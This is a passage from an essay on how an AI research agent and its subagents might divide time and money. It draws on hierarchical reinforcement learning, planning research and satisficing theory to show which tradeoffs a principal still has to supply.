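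This works only if the subagents measure value in the same unit. If the coverage subagent counted pages and the fact-checker counted errors, their requests would not be comparable, and the price that made them add up to 10 hours could split the time very poorly. Converting pages and errors into a common unit requires knowing how many extra pages would compensate the owner for one error. A price reduces what each subagent needs to know about the others' work, but someone still has to weigh breadth against accuracy.

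Trial and error within the report can't reveal how much the hours are worth on the grant application, because no subagent requests hours for it. If an hour on the application is worth 2 to this owner, the subagents should spend an hour on the report only when it adds at least 2, rather than 1.41, and they should leave half the time unused.

### What a subtask leaves behind

Budgets and prices cover the resources a subtask uses, but a subtask can also change the situation in which later work begins. Research on hierarchical reinforcement learning deals with this effect directly. In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Hierarchical methods make the problem easier to learn by dividing it into subtasks.

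Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) gives an example in which a robot starts in a room with two doors and has to reach a goal in the room to its right. Every move earns a reward of −1. The programmer creates one subtask for leaving the left room and another for reaching the goal. The first subtask treats both doors as equally good exits, so the robot learns to take the nearer one.

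The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door. Suppose the robot is 5 moves from the upper door and 3 from the lower. Going through the lower door takes 9 moves in total, and going through the upper door takes 7. If the robot picks the nearer door, it makes 2 extra moves, even though it leaves the left room as quickly as possible and then takes the shortest path to the goal.

Dietterich calls the robot's behaviour recursively optimal, meaning that its policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given its policies for any smaller subtasks inside it. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of any policy that fits the programmer's division of the task. Under such a policy, the robot would always use the upper door. It may still earn less reward than it would under the best possible policy, because the programmer's division may rule that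 policy out.

The programmer can fix this by assigning a value of −2 to leaving by the upper door and −6 to leaving by the lower door. The robot then makes the correct choice from every square. While it is in the left room, it needs only these two numbers, not a map of the right room. This is good evidence for local summaries, but the numbers come from solving the right room, so someone has to look beyond the subtask to supply them.

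A program can work out such values itself by guessing them, solving the subtasks, correcting the guesses and repeating. Dietterich notes that Dean and Lin proved that a method of this kind reaches a hierarchically optimal policy. But the method has to solve the problem repeatedly, which may take as long as solving it without subtasks, so Dietterich has the programmer specify the values. In his own experiments, he used a crude version, with 0 for ending a subtask as intended and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending it any other way.

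Badly chosen stopping rules can also prevent the robot from finishing. Suppose it can move back west, and the subtask for the right room ends when it reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left room. It then leaves the left room again and repeats this loop forever, meeting every subtask's stopping rule without reaching the goal.

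A practical advantage of recursive optimality is that a program can solve a subtask once and reuse the solution anywhere. A subagent that looks up company revenues is reusable in the same way. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the designer includes the relevant facts as parameters of a subtask. In the two-room example, a parameter could be the robot's destination. For the revenue subagent, it could be a note that the board will use the figures to choose a partner.

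Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a method that keeps hierarchical optimality while letting each part of a program ignore irrelevant details. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, explain how it divides the value of a choice into three parts:

*Q* = *Qr* + *Qc* + *Qe*

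The paper's example is a taxi on its way to pick up a passenger. *Qr* is the reward from the next move, which is just the penalty for making it. *Qc* is the reward from the rest of the drive to the passenger. *Qe*, the exit value, is the reward from everything after that, including this passenger's fare and all later ones.

The exit value could depend on almost anything in the taxi's future, which would make it impractical to learn. Marthi and colleagues show that a subtask can usually ignore most of it. The larger task supplies a value for each situation in which the subtask might end, and that value needs to reflect only the variables that matter to the larger task and that the subtask can affect. A taxi driver who owns shares can ignore their price while driving, because no choice of street changes it. If the taxi is going to a fixed address, the drive can end in only one way, so the exit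 value doesn't affect the choice of route. If the taxi has a fuel gauge, the exit value matters again, because different routes leave different amounts of fuel.

The choice of passenger, unlike the choice of street, affects where the taxi ends up. Marthi and colleagues compared learning methods on a six-by-six grid with two passengers. The method that ignored exit values too often accepted generous passengers going to remote places, where the taxi was badly positioned for its next fare. The loss was slight in this small world.

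An agent's unspent hours are like the taxi's fuel. Almost every subtask affects how many remain, and an hour is worth the exit value of having one more left. Other effects need values of their own. A subagent that emails a competitor to ask for its revenue may reveal that the battery maker plans to expand. The email takes a few seconds, so putting a value on time would not discourage it. The lead agent would have to tell the subagent that secrecy matters, or forbid it to contact other firms.

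### Where budgets and prices break down

The examples so far have mostly added the values of coverage and fact-checking together. But a report may be only as good as its weakest part, since a few wrong figures can discredit the rest. Suppose its value is the smaller of 8√*x* and 4√*y*. The best split of 10 hours is then 2 on coverage and 8 on fact-checking, which makes the report worth 11.3. The earlier split of 8 and 2 would make it worth only 5.7.

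At a price of 1.41, the subagents would still choose 8 hours and 2, because each would count the value of its own work as a separate contribution to the total. The lead agent could correct this by assigning them budgets of 2 and 8 hours, or by giving them adjusted weights of 1.6 and 3.2 and a price of about 0.57, which would lead them to choose those same hours. So the right local summary exists even here, but the lead agent can't find it without knowing how the parts combine.

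Prices have a different problem when work can't be divided. Suppose an agent has 6 hours, with no other use for them, and two chapters that would each take 4 hours and be worth 10 when finished but nothing before that. At any price below 2.5 an hour, both chapters are worth writing, which would take 8 hours, and at any price above 2.5, neither is worth writing. The agent should write one of them, but no price leads two independent subagents to that result, so someone has to assign the work directly. With a hundred small chapters, the same difficulty would affect only about one of them, so a lead agent could decide that one directly and use a price for the rest.

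Some work also serves several purposes at once. Blackorby and colleagues give the example of a household that gets warmth from both clothing and housing. Housing also provides shelter, and using it for one purpose leaves just as much for the other. The household can't choose its clothes well without information about its housing, and Blackorby and colleagues show that no price for warmth could guide its spending correctly. In the market report, a list of all the firms in the industry would help with estimating sales, describing competitors and checking facts. A subagent that knew only the value of the competitor chapter would spend too little time on the list.

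Even a correct summary can go out of date during the work. Suppose the agent starts with weights of *a* = 8 on coverage and *b* = 4 on fact-checking, then discovers almost immediately that a free public report already covers most of the market. The weight on coverage falls to 2, and the best split becomes 2 hours of coverage and 8 of fact-checking, which gives a report worth 14.1. If the subagents keep their original budgets of 8 and 2 hours, the report is worth 11.3, a fifth less. If they instead keep the original rule of stopping when the marginal value of an hour falls to 1.41, they work for only 2.5 hours in total and the report is worth 7.1, half the best value.

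The old value per hour is so harmful because it was high only while coverage needed the same hours. Once coverage needs less time, the value should fall to about 0.71. If it had instead reflected a grant application on which every hour was worth 1.41, stopping after 2.5 hours would be right. The subagents can't tell from the number alone which case they are in, but the lead agent can if it knows whether the hours have another use.

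The fixed budgets do well in the opposite case, where coverage turns out to be twice as valuable as expected. Then *a* rises to 16 and the best split is about 9.4 hours and 0.6, but keeping the old budgets loses only about 2% of the report's value. At the old price, though, the coverage subagent would ask for 32 hours. An agent that expects surprises should therefore be ready to revise a price and should also keep the overall limit in force.

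### How much more a longer task requires

How much an agent needs to know about the principal depends on how many things it can change that the principal will care about afterwards, so a long subtask does not always require more knowledge than a short one. Reading regulations for ten hours affects little besides the time left and the agent's notes. A two-minute email to a competitor can affect the firm for years.

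Longer tasks usually change more of the things the owner cares about. An agent that spends six months helping the firm enter the European market would affect its debts, suppliers, staff and reputation. The number of possible outcomes also grows quickly, since 10 facts with two possible results each have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million. If the owner values each fact separately, 20 numbers are enough to compare all of these outcomes. But if the value of one fact depends on another, the agent also needs to know how the owner values the combination. For example, the owner might accept a large loan only with a signed supply contract.

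Regular contact can keep this manageable. A lead agent that recalculates the price every two hours limits how long its subagents can work with a wrong one, and an owner who reviews the project every month can do the same for the lead agent. Drexler similarly argues that adopting a long-term plan need not mean a long-term commitment, because people normally revise their plans as circumstances and preferences change. This is a good reason to prefer many short assignments to one long one, though short assignments give less protection against irreversible actions, such as signing a five-year lease between two reviews.

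Christiano's ambitious learner is the extreme case because it is supposed to continue even if the person has died, when nobody could correct its prices or tell it what a new situation was worth. It would need a nearly complete model of the person's values, including how they would respond to circumstances they never considered. The battery maker's agent is in a much easier position because its job lasts hours and the owner will be there at the end.

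To decide whether to work for an eleventh hour, this agent needs to know what an hour of its time is worth to the owner, which is much less than a complete model of the owner's values. It doesn't need to know how the owner would rank every possible report, or why the grant application matters. But a value that is correct for one hour may be wrong for many. The owner might readily give up the first hour of work on the grant application and refuse to give up the last one before the deadline. An agent choosing between 2 hours and 10 therefore needs to know how the value of an hour changes over that range.

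## Do hierarchical planners settle the tradeoffs or take them as given?

The battery maker's agent needs to know what its time is worth and how the parts of the report combine. It may still need this information with a better planning method, one that divides the job into parts, lists the ways of doing each part, and lets an algorithm choose. Researchers built planners like this decades before language models. These older programs are useful evidence because they accept only explicit inputs, which makes it easy to see where each tradeoff comes from.

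### Task trees

A hierarchical planner works from a task tree, with the whole task at the top, subtasks below it, and actions the agent can carry out directly at the bottom. In *Design-to-Criteria Scheduling*, Wagner, Garvey and Lesser give the example of an agent that searches the web for someone thinking of buying a Nissan Maxima. Its two subtasks are to find reviews and to find the invoice price. Two websites offer reviews. Three offer prices: one is free, one charges $4.95 and one charges $9.95.

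The tree lists possible values, with probabilities, for the quality, cost and duration of every action. Quality is an abstract number for how much an action contributes to the whole task. The free price guide, for example, has a 95% chance of a result with quality 12 and a 5% chance of no useful result.

Each task also has a rule for combining the quality of its parts. At the top of the car tree, the agent must complete both subtasks, and their qualities add up. For reviews, it can use either site or both, and the qualities also add up. For prices, it can use any of the three sites, but only the best result counts.

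These rules already contain judgments about what the buyer wants. Counting only the best price makes sense for someone who needs one reliable figure, but a buyer who plans to haggle might want two figures to compare. If the battery maker's report lacked the chapter on safety rules, it would fail under a rule that requires every chapter but lose only a little value under one that adds up whichever chapters exist. A report that is only as good as its weakest part would need a rule that takes the minimum.

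According to a later paper also called *Design-to-Criteria Scheduling* (Wagner and Lesser, 1999), the numbers are estimates supplied by programmers or by a program that generates the tree, and learning can refine them over time.

### Scheduling to a client's criteria

The Design-to-Criteria scheduler, which dates from 1997, turns a task tree into a timetable of actions for a particular client. The client sets the relative importance of quality, cost, duration and certainty, as if moving sliders, and can add limits such as a maximum price. The scheduler then takes four steps:

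1. It builds rough plans from the bottom of the tree upwards. Each one lists the actions to use, without their order, and estimates the total quality, cost and duration. At every level the scheduler drops the plans that seem to fit the client's criteria poorly.
2. It picks the most promising rough plan for the whole task and uses rules of thumb to put the actions in order.
3. It looks for improvements to the resulting schedule and adds them to the list as new rough plans.
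4. It repeats the second and third steps until it meets a stopping condition.

For the car search, the same tree produced four different schedules for four clients:

| What the client wants | Sources used | Cost | Expected quality | Chance of at least that quality | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fast, free answer | One review site, free price guide | $0 | 21 | 93% | 255 seconds |
| Certainty about quality | One review site, $4.95 price service | $4.95 | 26 | 98% | 647 seconds |
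| High quality for at most $5, with no hurry | Both review sites, $4.95 price service | $4.95 | 40 | 78% | 920 seconds |
| The highest quality for at most $10, within 15 minutes | Both review sites, $9.95 price service | $9.95 | 46 | 74% | 698 seconds |

None of these schedules is better than another in every respect, so the tree alone can't determine which to use. For a client who cares only about expected quality and money, the choice depends on how many units of quality a dollar is worth. The $9.95 schedule is best below 1.2 units, the third schedule between 1.2 and about 3.8, and the free one above that.

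The schedule with 98% certainty is never the best of the four on expected quality, however the client weighs quality against money and time. It gains 5 units of quality over the free schedule for $4.95 and six and a half minutes. The $9.95 schedule gains another 20 units for $5 more and less than one extra minute, so anyone who accepts the first tradeoff should also accept the second. The 98% schedule suits only a client who values certainty in itself, so attitude to risk is again a separate input.

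### What a scheduler can work out for itself

A scheduler can still correct mistakes unrelated to the client's values. Wagner, Raja and Lesser (1999), in *Modeling Uncertainty and its Implications to Design-to-Criteria Scheduling*, give the example of a client who wants good information about computers within seven minutes and is willing to pay for it. The agent must get product names from one of two shops before it can look up reviews. One shop has an 80% chance of a result with quality 10, and the other has a 90% chance of a result with quality 8.5. The first shop looks better in isolation, with an expected quality of 8 against 7.65.

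But the reviews have an expected quality of 22.5, and the agent loses them too if the shop's site fails. Using the first shop gives an expected quality of 0.8 × (10 + 22.5) = 26, and the second gives 0.9 × (8.5 + 22.5) = 27.9. The more reliable shop is therefore better for any client who wants the highest expected quality, and the scheduler can calculate this without asking the client.

Wagner and colleagues call the second plan optimal because it takes about six minutes on average, but by their figures it has a 9% chance of missing the seven-minute deadline, which the first plan always meets. If a late answer is worth nothing to the client, the second plan's expected quality falls to about 25.4 and the first plan is better again. If a minute's delay hardly matters, the second remains better. The scheduler can calculate the chance of being late, but the client has to specify how much lateness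 matters.

Dividing a task into parts can also make a shared limit harder to respect. Wagner and Lesser describe a task with a five-minute deadline and two subtasks. Each subtask can take from 2 to 20 minutes, and longer work gives better results. If the client asks for the highest quality within the deadline, the scheduler keeps the highest-quality plans for each subtask as it moves up the task tree. These plans are slow, so no combination fits into five minutes. The scheduler has to divide the five minutes between the subtasks beforehand or keep a more varied sample of plans for each. Wagner and Lesser chose the varied sample because it takes less computation.

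Planning itself uses resources. In one example from Wagner, Garvey and Lesser, the client put 60% of the emphasis on short duration and 40% on quality. By dropping unpromising plans early, the scheduler examined 656 rough plans instead of 9,106, and the best were similar in quality and duration to the best of the larger set. Wagner, Garvey and Lesser call this approach satisficing, meaning that the scheduler accepts a good schedule without searching for the best possible one. The client or a default setting determines how many plans the scheduler drops, whatever the size of the task. The researchers acknowledge this as a weakness, because extra planning is only sometimes worth the time.

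Early filtering also makes mistakes in the criteria harder to notice. If the battery maker's agent assumes that speed matters most, it may discard every slow, thorough plan near the bottom of the tree. The owner would then see only quick plans and might never learn that an extra two hours would have produced a much better report.

### When not every goal fits

Classical planners take a fixed set of goals and fail if they can't achieve all of them. Over-subscription planning deals with problems that have more goals than the available resources allow. Smith's 2004 NASA paper, *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, gives the examples of space telescopes, which receive far more requests than they can fulfil, and a Mars rover with more rocks to visit than it has time or energy for.

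A simple method is to go through the goals in order of priority and accept each one that still fits the remaining budget. This can work for a satellite that loses little time turning from one target to the next. It works badly for a rover, because the energy needed to reach a rock depends on where the rover was before. In Smith's example, a rover has eight units of energy. From the starting point, sampling the first rock would take 7 units, photographing it would take 5, and photographing the second rock would also take 5. Any two of these figures add up to more than eight, but the rover can still sample and photograph the first rock, or photograph both rocks, because it has to make the long drive only once.

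Smith's method treats the choice of goals as an orienteering problem, in which a traveller with a fixed amount of fuel tries to collect the most valuable prizes from a network of cities. The solution suggests which goals to pursue and in what order, and a more detailed planner works out the actions. In tests with 10 to 100 rocks, the resulting plans were typically 10% to 30% better than those from simpler, greedy methods. In a typical case, the greedy method caught up once resources were plentiful.

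The algorithm computes that the rover can achieve two goals instead of one, but not which two are better, since that depends on whether a rock sample is worth more than a photograph. In the tests, Smith gave each experiment a random value from 1 to 5. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a real rover team would have to supply the values.

### A price or a limit

*Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions* (Katz, Keyder and colleagues, 2019) describes the difference between over-subscription and net-benefit planning as one of assumptions. Net-benefit planning assumes that the rewards for goals and the costs of actions share a scale, so a planner can subtract costs from rewards. Over-subscription planning treats the two as incomparable and needs a limit on cost instead.

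If a plan *π* has cost *c*(*π*) and leads to an outcome worth *u*(*π*), a net-benefit planner maximizes

*u*(*π*) − *c*(*π*)

while an over-subscription planner maximizes *u*(*π*) among plans with *c*(*π*) ≤ *b*, where *b* is the limit.

*Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search* (Domshlak and Mirkis, 2015) illustrates the practical difference with an example. A truck has to drive from A to B, where it can pick up two packages, and then to C. Each drive, loading or unloading counts as one action, so delivering one package takes four actions and delivering both takes six. With a limit of four actions, an over-subscription planner delivers one package.

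A net-benefit planner would never deliver only one package, as the plan under the cap does. If each package is worth *v*, delivering one gains *v* − 4 and delivering both gains 2*v* − 6. The truck should therefore stay where it is when *v* is below 3 and deliver both packages when *v* is above 3.

A common scale also makes planning easier. Domshlak and Mirkis show that a net-benefit problem reduces to finding a single shortest path. Over-subscription problems don't appear to reduce this way. The planner has to find the lowest-cost path to every valuable outcome, discard the paths that exceed the cost limit, and pick the most valuable outcome that remains.

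Over-subscription planning avoids comparing costs with benefits when the limit is a physical fact. Nobody decides how much sunlight reaches a rover's solar panels, and scientists can use the available energy without deciding how much of it a geological observation is worth, though they might still want to save some charge for the next day. But whoever sets a limit of 10 hours or €400 has already compared costs with benefits, whether carefully or not.

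### The Mars rover scientists

Even experts may not be able to state their tradeoffs before they see what is possible. *Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith, 2012) describes how NASA planned the work of its two Mars Exploration Rovers. During the first year, a group of scientists and engineers met every Martian night to decide what a rover should do the next day. Geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists wanted it to go to different places and take different measurements. Once the group agreed on goals, a specialist used planning software to arrange the activities on a timeline.

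A fully automatic planner would have needed a list of goals and their values at the start of the meeting, but Smith reports that the scientists didn't have one. At first they had no clear idea what the rover could achieve, what their goals should be, or how much each goal was worth relative to the others. They arrived at primary and secondary goals by proposing and examining options. Smith therefore argues for using the software much earlier in the process, to produce several substantially different plans for the scientists to criticize.

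Candidate plans make tradeoffs easier to settle because they narrow the question. If the rover can get both a rock sample and a photograph tomorrow, nobody needs to decide how the two compare in general. The battery maker might not be able to say how much the British market is worth to it, but might easily decide whether to cover Britain after learning that doing so would take three hours and leave no time to check the German figures.

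Scientists could also respond to a plan with conditions they might not have thought of in advance. One of Smith's examples is an instruction not to do two particular activities unless energy remains after all the other primary goals are met. To respond well, scientists need explanations, for example that delaying an activity until 4pm would mean photographing a rock after it has lost direct sunlight.

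In theory, a principal could state every exchange rate in a utility function without knowing which plans are possible, and leave the rest to the planner. If a sample is worth twice as much as a photograph, that holds whether or not the rover can reach the rock. But Smith reports that the scientists' preferences depended heavily on the rover's state, its resources and the other goals under consideration, and that they changed as the scientists made discoveries. A complete utility function would have had to cover all of these circumstances, including discoveries that nobody had made yet.

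Smith argues from experience with space missions, not from an experiment. Some of the difficulty probably arose because many specialists were involved, and the sole owner of a small firm may have a clearer idea of what they want. But Wagner, Garvey and Lesser argue that even a single client can't know beforehand what kinds of schedule are possible, because there are too many combinations, and may want to change the criteria after seeing that no schedule meets them. They proposed that the client and the scheduler negotiate during planning.

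Users, then, can probably give only some of the inputs at the start. The battery maker can immediately tell the agent not to spend more than €400 or contact competitors. But it may not be able to say how much accuracy it would give up for an extra country until the agent has a draft plan with estimated hours. The agent will get some poor answers if it asks about every tradeoff at the outset, and it will have to guess if it never returns with a plan.

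### Allocators for language-model workflows

Recent systems apply the same ideas to chains of language-model calls. *AgentTTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with several stages, such as finding relevant documents and then answering a question from them. Given a total compute budget, the system chooses a model for each stage and how many times to run it. The number of possible configurations grows quickly, reaching about 1.8 million for a software project with three stages and two available models.

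AgentTTS uses a language model to search through these configurations. The model proposes some, the system tries them on 50 sample problems, and the model uses the scores to write guidelines for its next proposals. On one set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, it found the best known configuration in 2.5 hours, while the fastest rival method took 8.3. It then answered 72% of new questions correctly, against 70% for the best rivals. On a similar set, it took 17.5 hours instead of 36.3, with the same accuracy of 74%. Its main advantage is therefore a faster search, with little or no gain in accuracy.

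The experiments also showed that the stages depend on each other. When the first stage found good documents, a mid-sized model gave its best answers after 10 attempts per question. With worse documents it needed 20, and with the worst it was still improving at 90. An allocator can learn this by trial, without asking the user.

The method takes its aims and limits as given. The benchmark supplied the score to maximize, and the researchers set the default budget at the computation needed to run the largest model once at every stage. They measured computation by the number of arithmetic operations, though they note that a user could prefer to measure money or waiting time. To use this method, the battery maker would need a few dozen sample reports and a way of scoring them. Someone would have to answer the hardest questions about what the owner wants before the method could be used, because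 the score depends on those answers.

A separate team, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Time, Within Budget*, let the user set the limits directly. Their example is someone who wants to polish a conference paper within eight hours for at most $100. The workflow already exists, as a set of subtasks some of which must wait for others. The planner maximizes

Pr(*T* ≤ *D* and *C* ≤ *B*)

which is the probability that the total time *T* stays within the deadline *D* and the total cost *C* within the budget *B*, with every subtask complete.

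For each subtask that is ready, the planner picks a model and runs 1, 4, 16 or 64 attempts in parallel. If one attempt has a 30% chance of success, four independent attempts have a 76% chance and sixteen have more than 99%, but the extra attempts use money that later subtasks may need. The planner simulates the rest of the workflow many times for each option and picks the one that most often leads to success. It then carries out that step and plans again from the actual result.

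Wang and colleagues tested this on programming tasks and mathematical proofs by replaying stored model runs. With budgets of $0.05, $1 and $20, their planner finished more workflows than either a fixed, even division of the budget or a simple rule for retrying failed subtasks. Its advantage was greatest at $0.05. At $1 and $20, it finished nearly all the workflows within two hours.

The planner also worked well with bad estimates. In the harshest test, the estimate for a model with a true success rate of 50% could easily be 20% or 80%, yet the share of workflows completed fell by at most about 6 percentage points. This is encouraging for agents that have to guess how hard each subtask is. The test didn't cover mistakes in the budget and deadline themselves, such as when a user types $20 but would be unhappy to spend more than $5.

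The objective also makes assumptions about value that the user might not share. It gives no value to unspent money, so the planner would spend another $15 to raise the chance of success from 98% to 99%. It treats a result that arrives one minute late, or a workflow with nine of its ten subtasks finished, as a complete failure. These assumptions suit a proof, which is useless with a step missing, and a conference with a strict deadline. They suit the market report much less, because the board could still use nine good chapters and the owner would like the unspent money back.

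The same simulations can estimate the chance of success for any budget and deadline before the work begins, so a user could compare the chances of success with $1 and $20 before choosing a budget. Smith wanted this kind of help for the rover scientists. It may be more valuable than enforcing a limit that the user picked without knowing what could be done within it.

### What the principal still has to supply

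Hierarchical planners take the tradeoffs as given. They work out what follows from the principal's priorities, which can be far too complicated for a person to do by hand, but every one of them needs values or limits from outside:

| Planner | What it computes | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Design-to-Criteria | A schedule that fits the client's criteria well | Importance of quality, cost, time and certainty; any limits; how the parts combine |
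| Net-benefit planning | The plan with the greatest value after costs | The value of each goal, on the same scale as costs |
| Over-subscription planning | The most valuable outcome within a limit | The relative value of goals; the limit, unless it is physical |
| AgentTTS | The configuration with the highest score for a fixed amount of compute | The score, the measure of cost and the total budget |
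| *On Time, Within Budget* | The steps most likely to finish the workflow within the limits | The budget, the deadline and what counts as finished |

Planners also need facts, such as how long an action takes and how often it fails, which an agent can estimate without asking the principal. The rules for combining quality mix facts and values. It is a fact that an agent can't look up reviews of a product before it knows the product's name, but whether a market report without a chapter on safety is worthless depends on what the principal needs it for.

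A planner can still reduce how much the principal has to specify. If it finds that two goals that seemed to compete both fit within the limit, as with the two rocks, the principal doesn't have to choose between them.

Today's language-model agents often write the task tree themselves, as the lead agent in Anthropic's research system does. Design-to-Criteria required someone to enter a quality score for every website, so it was clear that someone had made a judgment. A language model can produce a sensible-looking plan without stating any weights, but if the plan assigns eight subagents to research competitors and one to research safety rules, that split still implies a judgment about how much each matters to the owner.

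## Does aiming for "good enough" avoid the problem?

An agent that aims only for a good enough report might seem to need no weights or exchange rates. It could work until the report met some standard and then stop, without comparing the value of another hour of fact-checking with that of an hour on the grant application. This strategy is called satisficing, and the Design-to-Criteria scheduler uses it to limit its own planning.

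### Taking the first satisfactory option

The economist Herbert Simon set out the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and named it "satisficing" in another article a year later. In standard economic theory, people put a value on every possible outcome and rank the outcomes consistently. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in complex situations. He suggested that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look at options one at a time, and take the first satisfactory one. The dividing line is called the aspiration level. Someone selling a house, for example, might set it at $15,000 and accept the first offer of at least that much.

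Aiming for "good enough" can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. In two positions, he looked for a move, not necessarily the best one, that led to a clearly won game, and had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each.

Simon also considered the obvious objection that any sensible seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. He replied that the seller may never face that choice, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. He added that extra money beyond a certain point may matter so little to someone that "satisfactory or not" is a fair approximation of what they want.

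These replies describe different reasons for satisficing. One seller accepts $16,000 to save the effort of waiting for a better offer, but would gladly take $25,000 if it required no extra effort. Another accepts $16,000 because it clears a debt and they have little use for more.

The battery maker could have either reason for settling for "good enough". If the board wants a table of ten competitors and would ignore an eleventh, the threshold of ten is what the owner wants, and the agent doesn't need to know the value of further entries. It still needs to know how long to keep looking if it finds only nine. If the agent is looking for a distributor in the Netherlands, a better one is always worth having. The only reason to settle for less than the best is that looking takes time, so the threshold has to depend on what that time is worth.

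### Calculating the threshold

Simon noted that an economist would set the house seller's threshold at the price at which the seller is indifferent between selling and not selling, which he called "an opportunity cost concept". Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, showed how to calculate such a threshold for a general search problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. Opening a box costs *c*, and the searcher can stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

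Suppose the searcher already has a reward worth *z*. Opening one more box helps only if it contains a reward *x* greater than *z*, and the gain is then *x* − *z*. The reservation value is the *z* at which the expected gain equals the cost of looking:

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)]

With a reward below *z*, another look is worth its cost. With a reward above *z*, it isn't.

Suppose the agent scores each Dutch distributor from 0 to 1, and every score is equally likely. The chance that the next distributor beats *z* is 1 − *z*, and the average improvement when it does is (1 − *z*)/2. The condition becomes

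*c* = (1 − *z*)²/2

A perfect distributor is worth €5,000 to the firm, and lower scores are worth proportionally less. Investigating a candidate takes an hour, which would be worth €100 elsewhere. Each investigation therefore costs 0.02 of the value of a perfect distributor, and *z* is 0.8. One candidate in five scores above 0.8, so the agent investigates five on average.

If an hour is worth €400 elsewhere, the cost of a look rises to 0.08, the threshold *z* falls to 0.6, and the agent looks at 2.5 candidates on average. The threshold would also fall to 0.6 if an hour were still worth €100 but a perfect distributor were worth only €1,250. Because the threshold depends on the ratio between these two values, choosing one implies an exchange rate between quality and effort. An owner who asks for a distributor scoring "at least 0.8" has set that rate, perhaps without thinking about it.

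When the sources differ, each has its own reservation value. Weitzman proves that the searcher should open the box with the highest one first and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. The results can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies to cut its costs:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
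| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation value | 55.8 | 58.0 |

At an interest rate of 10% per period, the company should try omega first, even though alpha looks better by every usual measure. If omega succeeds, the company saves the cost of developing alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. At 15%, however, the reservation values are about 52 for alpha and 41 for omega, so the company should start with alpha. Discounting for delay therefore affects which option a searcher tries first as well as when it stops.

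Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher knows the odds for each box, opens one box at a time, learns nothing from one box about another, and has no deadline. Research agents often break these assumptions, for example by running several subagents in parallel. Their best thresholds would differ but would still depend on the resources needed to look.

In Simon's appendix, a seller with a deadline should accept any offer above what they could expect to get by waiting. Suppose the seller has four days and receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and lapses overnight. The best thresholds for the four days are about 0.70, 0.63, 0.50 and 0. Waiting costs nothing here, so only the deadline lowers the threshold.

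### Thresholds that change with experience

To calculate the best acceptance price, Simon's seller needs almost complete information about future offers. Simon thought people do something simpler. They start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Their aspiration level, the least they will accept, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

This is useful for an agent that doesn't know how good Dutch distributors are. But the agent also has to decide how quickly to lower its standards. If it starts by demanding a score of 0.95 and lowers the threshold by 0.05 after each unsuitable candidate, it looks at 5.3 candidates on average. If it lowers the threshold by 0.20 each time, it looks at 3.2. The agent can learn from the candidates how good distributors usually are, but not whether two more hours of searching are worth the owner's money,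 so it implicitly decides that when it chooses the step size.

The agent could also keep its standards and look elsewhere, perhaps by including Belgian firms. Simon calls this persistence. He notes that one could calculate the best degree of persistence if the benefits and the cost of finding new options were measurable in money. His theory is for people who generally don't know these costs and have no weights for comparing their goals. He wanted to explain how people can act sensibly without that knowledge, and didn't argue that they would do worse with it.

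### When the agent can't meet every threshold

An agent can also have several thresholds. In Simon's example, someone choosing a job looks for an acceptable salary, climate and level of prestige without converting them into a common unit. The battery maker could ask for at least eight countries, with at least 60% of the figures checked, within 10 hours. These thresholds are much easier to state than the weights *a* and *b*. But as Simon acknowledges, there may be no option that meets every threshold.

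Reinhard Selten (2011) argues in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* that people can't form a consistent set of utilities and probabilities, because even checking a large set for consistency takes too much computation. In his theory of aspiration adaptation, which he had also published in 1998, a decision-maker has several goals, each with a scale of possible levels. If the current levels are achievable, the decision-maker raises one of them, trying the most urgent goal first. If they are not, the decision-maker lowers the level of one goal, the retreat variable, until the plan becomes achievable. The process ends when no level can go any higher.

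Suppose each country takes the agent one hour to cover, and each 10% of the figures takes one hour to check. Covering eight countries and checking 60% of the figures would take 14 hours, but the agent has only 10. If coverage is the retreat variable, the agent reports on four countries with 60% of the figures checked. If checking is the retreat variable, it reports on all eight countries with only 20% checked. The procedure works in both cases, but someone has to choose the retreat variable, and that choice determines which report the owner gets.

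Choosing a retreat variable, the target to relax first, is still easier than setting weights. An owner can say "drop countries before you drop checks" without knowing how many countries one check is worth. But this instruction can go wrong if the shortage is large, because someone who would give up two countries to keep the checks might not give up six.

Selten and his colleagues tested the theory by having participants run a simulated monopoly for 50 periods, for pay proportional to total profit. In 92% of periods, participants set more than one goal. Those who more often set goals that let them control profit, investment in quality and advertising tended to earn more. One participant who did so in every period earned over 94% of the highest possible profit. This is encouraging, but people who understood the market better may have chosen better goals. The experimenters also supplied an overall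 aim, total profit, so participants had a way to tell which short-term goals mattered.

In a second experiment, participants ran a financial institution that faced rare crises. Those who chose only their investments took more and more risk as quiet periods passed. Those who also had to set goals, such as the level of defaults the institution should survive, kept their risk steadier. According to Selten, setting the goals made them realise that they had learned nothing about crises from the quiet periods. An explicit threshold may therefore help partly by stopping a standard from slipping unnoticed.

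### Would a satisficer overspend?

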